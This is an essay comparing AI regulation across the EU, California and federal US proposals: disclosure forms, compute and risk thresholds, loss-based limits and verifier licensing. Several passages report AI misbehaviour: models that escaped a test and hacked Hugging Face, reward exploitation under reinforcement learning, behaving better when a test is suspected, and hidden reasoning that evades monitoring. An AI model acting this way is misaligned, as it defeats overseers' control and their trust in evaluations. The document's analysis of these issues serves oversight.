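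The training-data summary is a separate, public document that the AI Act itself requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline", so developers may disclose more. Developers must name the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they used and state when they used them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

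California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists seven items the report must include: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that removes trade secrets or security details must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

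AB 2013 covers many more companies because it applies to generative AI of any size that Californians can use, even for free. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post documentation about their training data. The documentation must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the datasets contain personal information, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

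The G7's Hiroshima framework is voluntary and began in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents*. Companies answer questions under seven headings, such as risk management and information security, and the OECD publishes the answers. These answers mostly describe the company's practices rather than one model, so they could provide background for the other documents but not replace them.

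### One model, several documents

Suppose a developer releases a large language model in both California and the EU.

| Field | EU | California | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | First release anywhere, and release in the EU | Release date | Write once |
| Types of output | Required | Required | Write once |
| Uses | Either intended or restricted uses | Both | Write once, covering both |
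| Number of parameters | Two significant figures or a range, depending on the reader | Not required | Convert |
| Amount of training data | One or two significant figures for regulators | Public, but a range is allowed | Convert |
| Scraped websites | Public list of the top 10 percent of domains | High-level summary of sources | Convert |
| Supplier of a private dataset | General description if the dataset is not publicly known | "Sources or owners", with no trade-secret exception | Possible conflict |

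The conversions are easy if the developer records the most precise version first. Software can turn an exact count, such as 730 billion parameters, into a range, but it cannot recover the count from the range. Differences in layout should also cause little trouble. California accepts the SB 53 entries as part of a longer model card, and companies that sign the EU code may use their own document if it contains everything on the form.

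The last row is harder. Suppose the developer has licensed articles from a medical publisher and considers the deal secret. No law forbids it to name the publisher, so it can comply with every rule. But if AB 2013 requires the name, the developer loses the secrecy that the EU's documents allow, because people in the EU can read what it publishes in California. The strictest public disclosure requirement therefore determines what becomes public in every jurisdiction.

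It is unclear whether AB 2013 requires naming the medical publisher. According to the California law firm ECJ, legislators replaced an earlier requirement to describe each dataset with one for a "high-level summary". Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law does not define "high-level". OpenAI's published summary lists broad categories such as public material, data from partnerships, and information from users. If that level of detail satisfies the law, the publisher can remain anonymous and there is no conflict.

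Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. xAI had claimed that the state was taking its property, but the judge found this claim too abstract, PPC Land reports. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. xAI argues that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

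In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a general summary would reveal much. For example, a company could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. He also suggests that disclosure to regulators alone might serve part of the public interest, which is roughly how the EU form works. But outside researchers would then lose information about training data that they could use to look for possible poisoning or for test questions the model has already seen.

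### How much the requirements overlap

Digital Policy Alert (2024), a project that tracks digital regulation, compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. It found 74 requirements, of which only three appeared in every jurisdiction: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

Documentation is one of the few things that all seven jurisdictions require, but the specific duties can be very different. The EU form and the SB 53 report are both technical documentation, yet only four of California's seven basic entries (release date, output types, intended uses and restrictions) clearly match fields on the EU form. The comparison of the seven jurisdictions dates from June 2024, before either document existed.

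Etemad looked more closely at five Canadian jurisdictions: the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. He extracted 127 requirements and mapped them to a list of controls, which are actions an organization can take to satisfy several rules at once, such as setting up an AI governance committee. The list had 31 controls in 2025 and has 57 now. He found 23 requirements that overlapped between jurisdictions and only two potential conflicts. In one, federal rules call for outside reviewers while Ontario emphasizes internal governance, but an organization can do both.

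These numbers are uncertain. Etemad counts 47 federal requirements, but his seven groups add up to 57. British Columbia has policies rather than an AI law, and the AI sections of Ontario's law still await regulations, so some of the Ontario requirements are predictions. The federal directive applies to federal institutions, Ontario's law to the provincial public sector, and Quebec's to private companies, so hardly any organization would face all five sets of rules. There are few conflicts partly because the rules mostly govern different organizations.

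### What the paperwork costs

Etemad also gives figures on the work and expense of compliance, which he attributes to data from 15 organizations. Meeting each jurisdiction's rules separately takes 12 to 16 weeks per AI system and produces three to five sets of documents, with 60 to 70 percent of the content repeated. Outside experts cost another $45,000 to $75,000 per system when an organization lacks its own.

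He works at Scitus Solutions, the company that developed the framework, and names no outside funder. His account of his methods does not mention a survey, so readers cannot tell how he chose the organizations or what he asked them. He estimates that his framework would cut the work to 6 to 8 weeks, but he bases this on invented scenarios and acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework in real organizations. His figure of more than $500,000 a year for an organization with ten systems also seems too high. Ten assessments at his prices would cost $450,000 to $750,000, but an organization would not need to repeat them all every year.

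While preparing the AI Act, the European Commission paid the research center CEPS and two consulting firms to estimate the cost of complying with the draft rules. In 2021 they put it at €29,277 for a typical high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Documents and record-keeping accounted for €4,390, or 15 percent, and making the system accurate and robust accounted for €10,733. They based these figures on assumptions about how many hours each task would take, because no company had yet complied with the law.

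Neither estimate covers a frontier model sold in both California and the EU. Writing a few more pages can hardly matter to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but it might matter to a small company that adapts someone else's model. As with pesticides, though, shared tests would probably save more than shared forms.

### Two accounting standards in one stock market

Company accounts are an older kind of compulsory documentation, and investors have long had to read accounts prepared under more than one standard. American companies follow US accounting rules (US GAAP), while most other countries require or allow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). If a company spends $10 million developing a product, IFRS may require it to spread the cost over several years, while US GAAP usually requires it to deduct the whole amount from that year's profit.

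Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States used to publish a reconciliation, which started with their profit under their own accounting rules and adjusted it step by step to the figure under American rules. The two figures could differ widely. For 1993, the carmaker Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of 1,839 million marks under American rules.

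In November 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP if they used IFRS exactly as the international standards board issued it. Companies using a national variant or other rules still had to provide a reconciliation. There was reason to worry about the change, because Chen and Sami (2008) had found that investors traded more when the adjustments were larger, which suggests that they used the information. Henry, Lin and Yang (2009) examined European companies' reconciliations for 2004 to 2006 and found that the differences between the two sets of figures had shrunk but were still significant.

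*Does eliminating the Form 20-F reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP have capital market consequences?* (Kim, Li and Li, 2012) found no sign that, after the reconciliation requirement ended, the companies' shares became harder to trade, raising money became more expensive, or analysts' forecasts got worse. The companies also did not start publishing reconciliations voluntarily, as they might have if investors had missed them. The study could have overlooked a small effect, especially since the financial crisis began soon after the change. Still, it is fairly good evidence that one market can use two standards without requiring companies to reconcile them.

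AI documentation is not ready for the same treatment. Both accounting standards were detailed, outside auditors checked the results, and professional analysts could read statements prepared under either one. The two standards boards had also been working since 2002 to bring their rules closer together. No auditor has to check an AB 2013 summary, and a developer can answer much of it in a few general phrases. California could still copy the SEC's method on a small scale by accepting the EU's training-data summary, with a short supplement for any of the twelve topics it leaves out. The EU could not easily accept California's summary in return, because that summary need not list domains.

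### Nutrition labels and box-ticking

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single file that would travel with an AI system, like a nutrition label on food. Software could read the file, so each regulator could pick out the fields it needs and apply its own limits. The paper's example describes a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. One entry is a disparate impact ratio of 0.87, which means that one group gets a favorable result 87 percent as often as another. Using the same file, a country that required at least 0.8 would accept the system and one that required at least 0.9 would reject it.

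Supporters of the documentation format hope that large buyers will spread it without a treaty. The software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, spread this way, becoming a standard requirement after the US government began to demand it from suppliers.

A common objection is that companies will fill in a fixed form without making their systems any safer, and the example shows how easily this could happen. The example doesn't identify the two groups behind the 0.87. It gives energy use as 0.05 kilowatt-hours "per 1k", which could mean a thousand patients or a thousand words. Its entry for NIST's risk management framework is "MANAGE", one of four functions that every organization using the framework is supposed to carry out, so the hospital learns nothing from it. A program that checked only for blank fields would still accept the form. Wasi and colleagues call for fuller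 definitions elsewhere, and a regulator could make those fields compulsory too.

They also address dishonest entries. A digital signature does not guarantee that a score is accurate, so they want independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data. This would expose an invented score, but if the developer had picked an unusually easy set of patients, the auditor would get the same inflated score. The spot checks they propose on the system in use should work better, because the developer does not choose which patients arrive at the hospital.

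The form may also fall behind the technology. Wasi and colleagues suggest revising the core every few years and adding field-specific modules more often. Even that schedule may be optimistic, because drug regulators needed almost fourteen years to move to a new version of their side-effect report.

A looser form can still lead to box-ticking. AB 2013 lets developers describe their training data in their own words, and an illustrator who reads OpenAI's summary cannot tell whether the company used her drawings. The EU's list of domains is more rigid but more useful, because the owner of a large website can search the site's server records for visits from the developer's crawler and check whether the site is on the list.

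Risk assessments are harder to reduce to fields like these. A developer that discovers a danger nobody anticipated when the form was designed will need room to explain in prose what the model did and why that was alarming.

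## Thresholds for which models are covered and how much risk is allowed

A developer has to document a model or report its failures only if the law covers that model. Laws on frontier models mostly set the threshold for coverage by the amount of computation used in training. A second kind of threshold marks the point at which a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Legislators have written the first kind as a number but have largely left the second to AI companies, whose wordings are hard to compare.

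### Counting computation

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 computing operations used in training. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below the states' threshold.

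A training run would cost about $14 million at the European threshold and $140 million at the American one, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Above the line | The law presumes "systemic risk", but the developer can argue against it | The law covers the model |
| Below the line | The European Commission can still designate a model | The law does not cover the model |
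| What counts | Includes pretraining, fine-tuning and making synthetic training data | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |

The gap may now contain some of the best models in the world. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

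Better algorithms are the main reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. That developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for producing training data, but California's definition does not mention either. The kind of training also matters because, as Epoch AI notes, some techniques produce more ability than others from the same amount of computation.

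The two thresholds do not conflict for a company that sells the same model in the EU and the United States. For a model of 4 × 10^25 operations, the company follows the EU's rules and has no duties under the state laws. But it then reports incidents to the EU and not to California. If someone stole the model's weights in San Francisco and used them to injure people, SB 53 would not require a report. A developer that sold the model only in the United States would not have to report the theft to the EU either.

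Most of this harm comes from how high the American threshold is, not from its difference from the EU's. If the EU had also chosen 10^26, even fewer authorities would hear about such a model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 that would apply only to large developers.

Even with the same numerical threshold, the European and California laws might not cover the same models, because their methods of counting computation differ. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 under the European method, but it may be only 0.8 × 10^25 under California's. Regulators would have to agree on what to count before a shared threshold could reliably cover the same models.

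### What companies call too dangerous

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company wrote its own thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company policies in 2025 and found that nine included thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight included conditions for halting development.

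*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of policies dated between April 2025 and April 2026 from three companies.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
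| OpenAI ("High") | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the harm that would follow, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's earlier policy described dangerous cyber abilities but put off setting a threshold, and in February 2026 the company dropped the cyber category.

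Two models released in April 2026 showed the effect. Testers gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack six times, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but it had not promised in advance to take any at that level of capability.

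Anterola and colleagues define harmonization as "a common minimum floor together with a shared measurement procedure". Companies could be stricter than the floor, but they would all have to measure the same way.

### Attempts, success and damage

To put different wordings on one scale, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, the average damage per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

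Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $50 million a year. With a new model, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 8 percent of the time, which raises the expected harm by $70 million to $120 million.

The model would have added $25 million in harm if it had only increased the number of attempts, and $30 million if it had only raised the success rate. The other $15 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. A test that measures only whether a model makes attacks more successful would therefore miss more than a third of the added harm.

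The added harm also depends on who can use the model, so the same model could be acceptable if released one way and not another. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service. If checks on customers cut the factor to 0.1, the model in the example adds $7 million of harm. If the developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can remove the safeguards, the factor might be 1.5 and the added harm $105 million.

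### A floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that open access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They compare this with the $1 billion in property damage that California and New York use to define a catastrophic risk. However, the legal threshold applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total, mostly from many small crimes.

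The $68 billion estimate is very rough. About 73 percent of it comes from simple attacks such as phishing, and the calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders, who may benefit most against those attacks. Without simple attacks, the estimate is about $18 billion. If the cost of cybercrime is also at the bottom of its range, the estimate falls to less than $4 billion, which is still above $1 billion. But the exposure factors and the assumptions about how much AI helps attackers are the authors' own. By their figures, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of open access to stay under $1 billion, and nobody has shown that any existing system of customer checks achieves this.

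The proposed floor does not depend on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the entire 32-step attack, using the same test software as every other model and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. No model had done this before 2026. A threshold between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than one at, say, a 5 percent success rate. Higher floors would apply to models that can find unknown vulnerabilities and to models that can break into well-defended targets without human help.

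A single lucky attempt can still trigger the safeguards under Anterola and colleagues' rule, which was meant to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the statistical method they chose, one success is always enough. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The strictness of the floor therefore depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of triggering the safeguards in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. Regulators would have to set the same number of attempts for everyone, or require at least two or three successes.

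They would also need new legal powers. SB 53 penalizes a developer for violating its own safety framework, not for failing to meet a common minimum standard, so a company whose framework has no cyber threshold doesn't violate that framework by ignoring a shared one.

### Too little evidence on biological weapons

Company policies agree more closely on biological weapons, at least at the lower threshold, where all three describe help for non-experts. The agreement may be shallow, since Anthropic has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's threshold and that it will probably revise the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated some models as having reached their thresholds as a precaution, while Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own. Without a shared test, outsiders can't tell whether the models differed or the companies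 just judged them differently.

Anterola and colleagues could not turn these wordings into a number. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning to release, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that three stages have chances of 50, 5 and 2 percent. The overall chance is then 0.05 percent. A model that made the first stage certain would only double it to 0.1 percent, because the other two would be as hard as before.

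Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, which matters most in the early stages. The later stages depend on hands-on skill and physical obstacles, and experts have not agreed on how to test what AI contributes to them. Some stages can also be passed in more than one way. If an attacker has two independent routes through the 5 percent stage, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through is 9.75 percent, so counting only one route would understate the danger by almost half. Anterola and colleagues give no figures for the number of attempts or the casualties, and conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a defensible floor.

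Any common threshold regulators set now would be a guess, but they could agree on which measurements are missing and share the cost of making them.

### Automated AI research

The third danger is that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose the ability to oversee it. Because this could lead to many kinds of harm, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the usual rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, rather than trying to add up the harms. For example, if a capability index had risen by one point a month for two years, a model that raised it by six points in a month would require safeguards. They find that this test would cover what all three companies' policies describe.

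The choice of index could decide whether a model breaks the trend. According to 机器之心, METR found that one measure of OpenAI's progress, how well its models predict text, had improved roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while a broader capability index showed no comparable acceleration. The full title of METR's own capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

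A test of speed would also miss AI that became able to run a laboratory by itself through steady progress along the old trend.

### The race to the bottom and the reply

The main argument for a minimum standard is that safeguards take money and time, so a careful company loses customers to a careless one. Vague thresholds make this worse because the careless company can claim that its commitments are much the same as the careful one's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection, and Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem".

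OpenAI's policy considers "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what is already available elsewhere. This is sensible for one company, but it can lower the standard for all of them. Suppose a model would add $70 million of harm if it were the only one of its kind, but only $5 million if attackers could already use a rival's model. Once one company releases such a model without safeguards, every other company can argue that releasing its own would add little harm.

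Anterola and colleagues describe the race as a possibility and do not document a case. Anthropic's decision to drop its cyber category would fit the theory, but they offer no evidence that competition was the reason. Companies have also sought stricter rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the incident.

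The argument that societies may reasonably accept different risks works best when the harm stays within the country that accepts the risk, as when a country approves a pesticide for its own fields. Countries might also disagree about releasing a model with strong hacking skills. One whose hospitals run on old software might want to keep the model away from the public, while another might accept more attacks because its software companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. But hackers can use a model from the permissive country to attack hospitals anywhere, so patients in the stricter country bear part of the risk without having accepted it.

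The other reply is that a number fixed too early may be wrong, as the computation threshold already seems to be. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10^26 operations, before any developer was known to have trained such a model, and the states later wrote the same figure into law. Within about three years, companies were building some of the best models with less computation. A mistaken floor for cyber risk could last just as long. If it were too low, companies might also treat meeting it as proof that a model was safe.

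This is a stronger objection to a uniform limit than to a uniform measurement. If every developer ran the same 32-step attack under the same conditions and published the results, governments could set different limits and still compare models. They could also change a limit without repeating the measurements. A floor would then be most useful for the cross-border dangers that people can already measure, which for now means cyberattacks more than biological weapons.

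### Pacing progress by perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies argued in public over what a shared limit should measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about each next token as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

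Loss is a useful measure because it summarizes many abilities in one number and keeps falling after benchmarks have become too easy. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, before they use reinforcement learning to teach the model to carry out tasks. They might therefore use it to anticipate dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computation misses. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI published loss figures that fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model.

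On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and agreed that companies need shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. The first is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

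| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how training ends or measuring loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost almost nothing. To look weaker on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

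Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Heavy reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewards it. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect a test, which may have made it behave better. He also concedes OpenAI's point that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

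The first objection is the best supported, but it does not make a loss limit useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models with published weights and the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as at the frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the most advanced companies are similar, a limit would slow progress by up to half but not stop it. Ivanov doubts that the result would reliably apply to those companies, since under a limit they would put far more effort into the other stages.

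The companies also cannot yet compare their figures. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761, but each company uses its own text and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Models also divide text into tokens differently (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 500, but one divides the page into 500 tokens and the other into 625, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to test on the same text, and someone would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

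AI companies have begun to cooperate in some ways without a common limit. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits that could loosen as safeguards improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Both companies have also agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them and access unreleased models.

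Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track that speedup, including measuring the share of research that AI performs. A mixture is harder to game than a single number, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. With limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for the index, GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the loss limit and o3 only the index limit. Both models would have had to wait if crossing either limit triggered a pause, but neither would have if a pause required crossing both.

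## The FRONTIER Act and what states may vary

AI companies could argue about a shared limit for years because none of them can bind the others, but Congress can bind them all. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set national rules for frontier models on safety documents, outside audits and incident reports. The version Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 would also have stopped states from making their own rules on these subjects. In November, Trahan announced a version that would let states set stricter rules.

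Earlier attempts to limit state AI laws offered little in exchange. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The June draft from Trahan and Obernolte contained federal safety rules, but it would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected courts to read that phrase broadly enough to override California's training-data law, AB 2013, and a Texas ban on developing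 AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

### Who would have to do what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers if they have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The upper two tiers also depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and across all of a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added at this tier |
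|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the government; regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

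A developer must meet both the spending and earnings thresholds to move up a tier. A company that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need a licensed verifier, however dangerous its model was.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and receive the incident reports. The bill's definition of an incident is broader than the states' shared definition because it includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. The bill might have covered the hack of Hugging Face that SB 53 missed, if the models were large enough, although it does not define "loss of control" either. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so filing a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

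### Licensing the verifiers

The compliance auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company that promises very little can easily pass. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, must judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

An applicant for a verifier's license submits a plan that states which benchmarks and methods it will use and how it will keep them up to date. The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate. A developer that hires a verifier must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems,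 and the verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether the proposed fixes are enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

Bullock, who researches AI law, uses Illinois to explain why licensing matters. The state requires audits but does not license auditors. Developers there will choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. Only the possibility of a lawsuit would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor that approves everything.

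The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose their verifiers, and it protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The remaining threat is losing their license. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This threat would work best if the government caught bad verifiers before a disaster, and the bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order another assessment to check the first.

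The standard they apply is vague. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no method for comparing the two. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and that the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. If one puts the chance of that accident at 1 percent, they will calculate an expected harm of $10 billion and pass the model, while the other, who puts it at 10 percent, will calculate $100 billion and fail it. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow such gaps. If they don't, the license could repeat the early problem with the Common Criteria, under which two products with the same certificate had been through very different checks.

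### What states would lose and keep

Section 9 of the July bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of this ban.

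States keep their general laws, such as those on fraud, along with rules on how people and businesses use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchases of AI. The three areas don't include watermarks or summaries of training data unrelated to catastrophic risk, so California could probably keep both its AI Transparency Act and AB 2013. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that break the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block or pause theirs.

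Some of the bill's wording could lead to litigation. SB 53 predates the bill, so a court might decide that SB 53's obligations are not "new", whatever the sponsors intended. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) says that experts also disagree about which laws count as generally applicable.

Frontier developers would face the same incident-reporting rule in every state, because the act combines a federal rule with a ban on state rules. For developers of smaller models, the act would limit state reporting rules without adding a federal one, because the ban in Section 9 covers incidents involving any AI model while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. If someone stole the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, federal law would not require a report, and no state could require one from the developer under an AI law. Section 9 might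 also stop a state from making AI developers report errors that injured hospital patients. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that drafting problems could extend preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers.

The gap could grow as algorithms improve, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computation threshold but not lower it.

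ARI also objects that preemption would begin immediately while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Suppose the July version became law on July 1, 2027. States would have to stop enforcing their reporting rules that day, but the federal government would have until December 28 to set up a way to receive reports. Large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks. If the first verifier got its license that month, the largest developers could wait until July 2029 to hire one. Congress could avoid these gaps by letting each state rule stand until its federal replacement was working.

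### The change to a floor

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would not override state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast reports that she had not released the full text by November 29.

Much depends on how that text defines "more protective". California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would presumably give way to the federal 72 hours, and Illinois could keep its audits if they went further than the federal ones. But a state could also ask for the same facts as the federal government on a different form, add one question, and call the form stricter even though it made no one safer.

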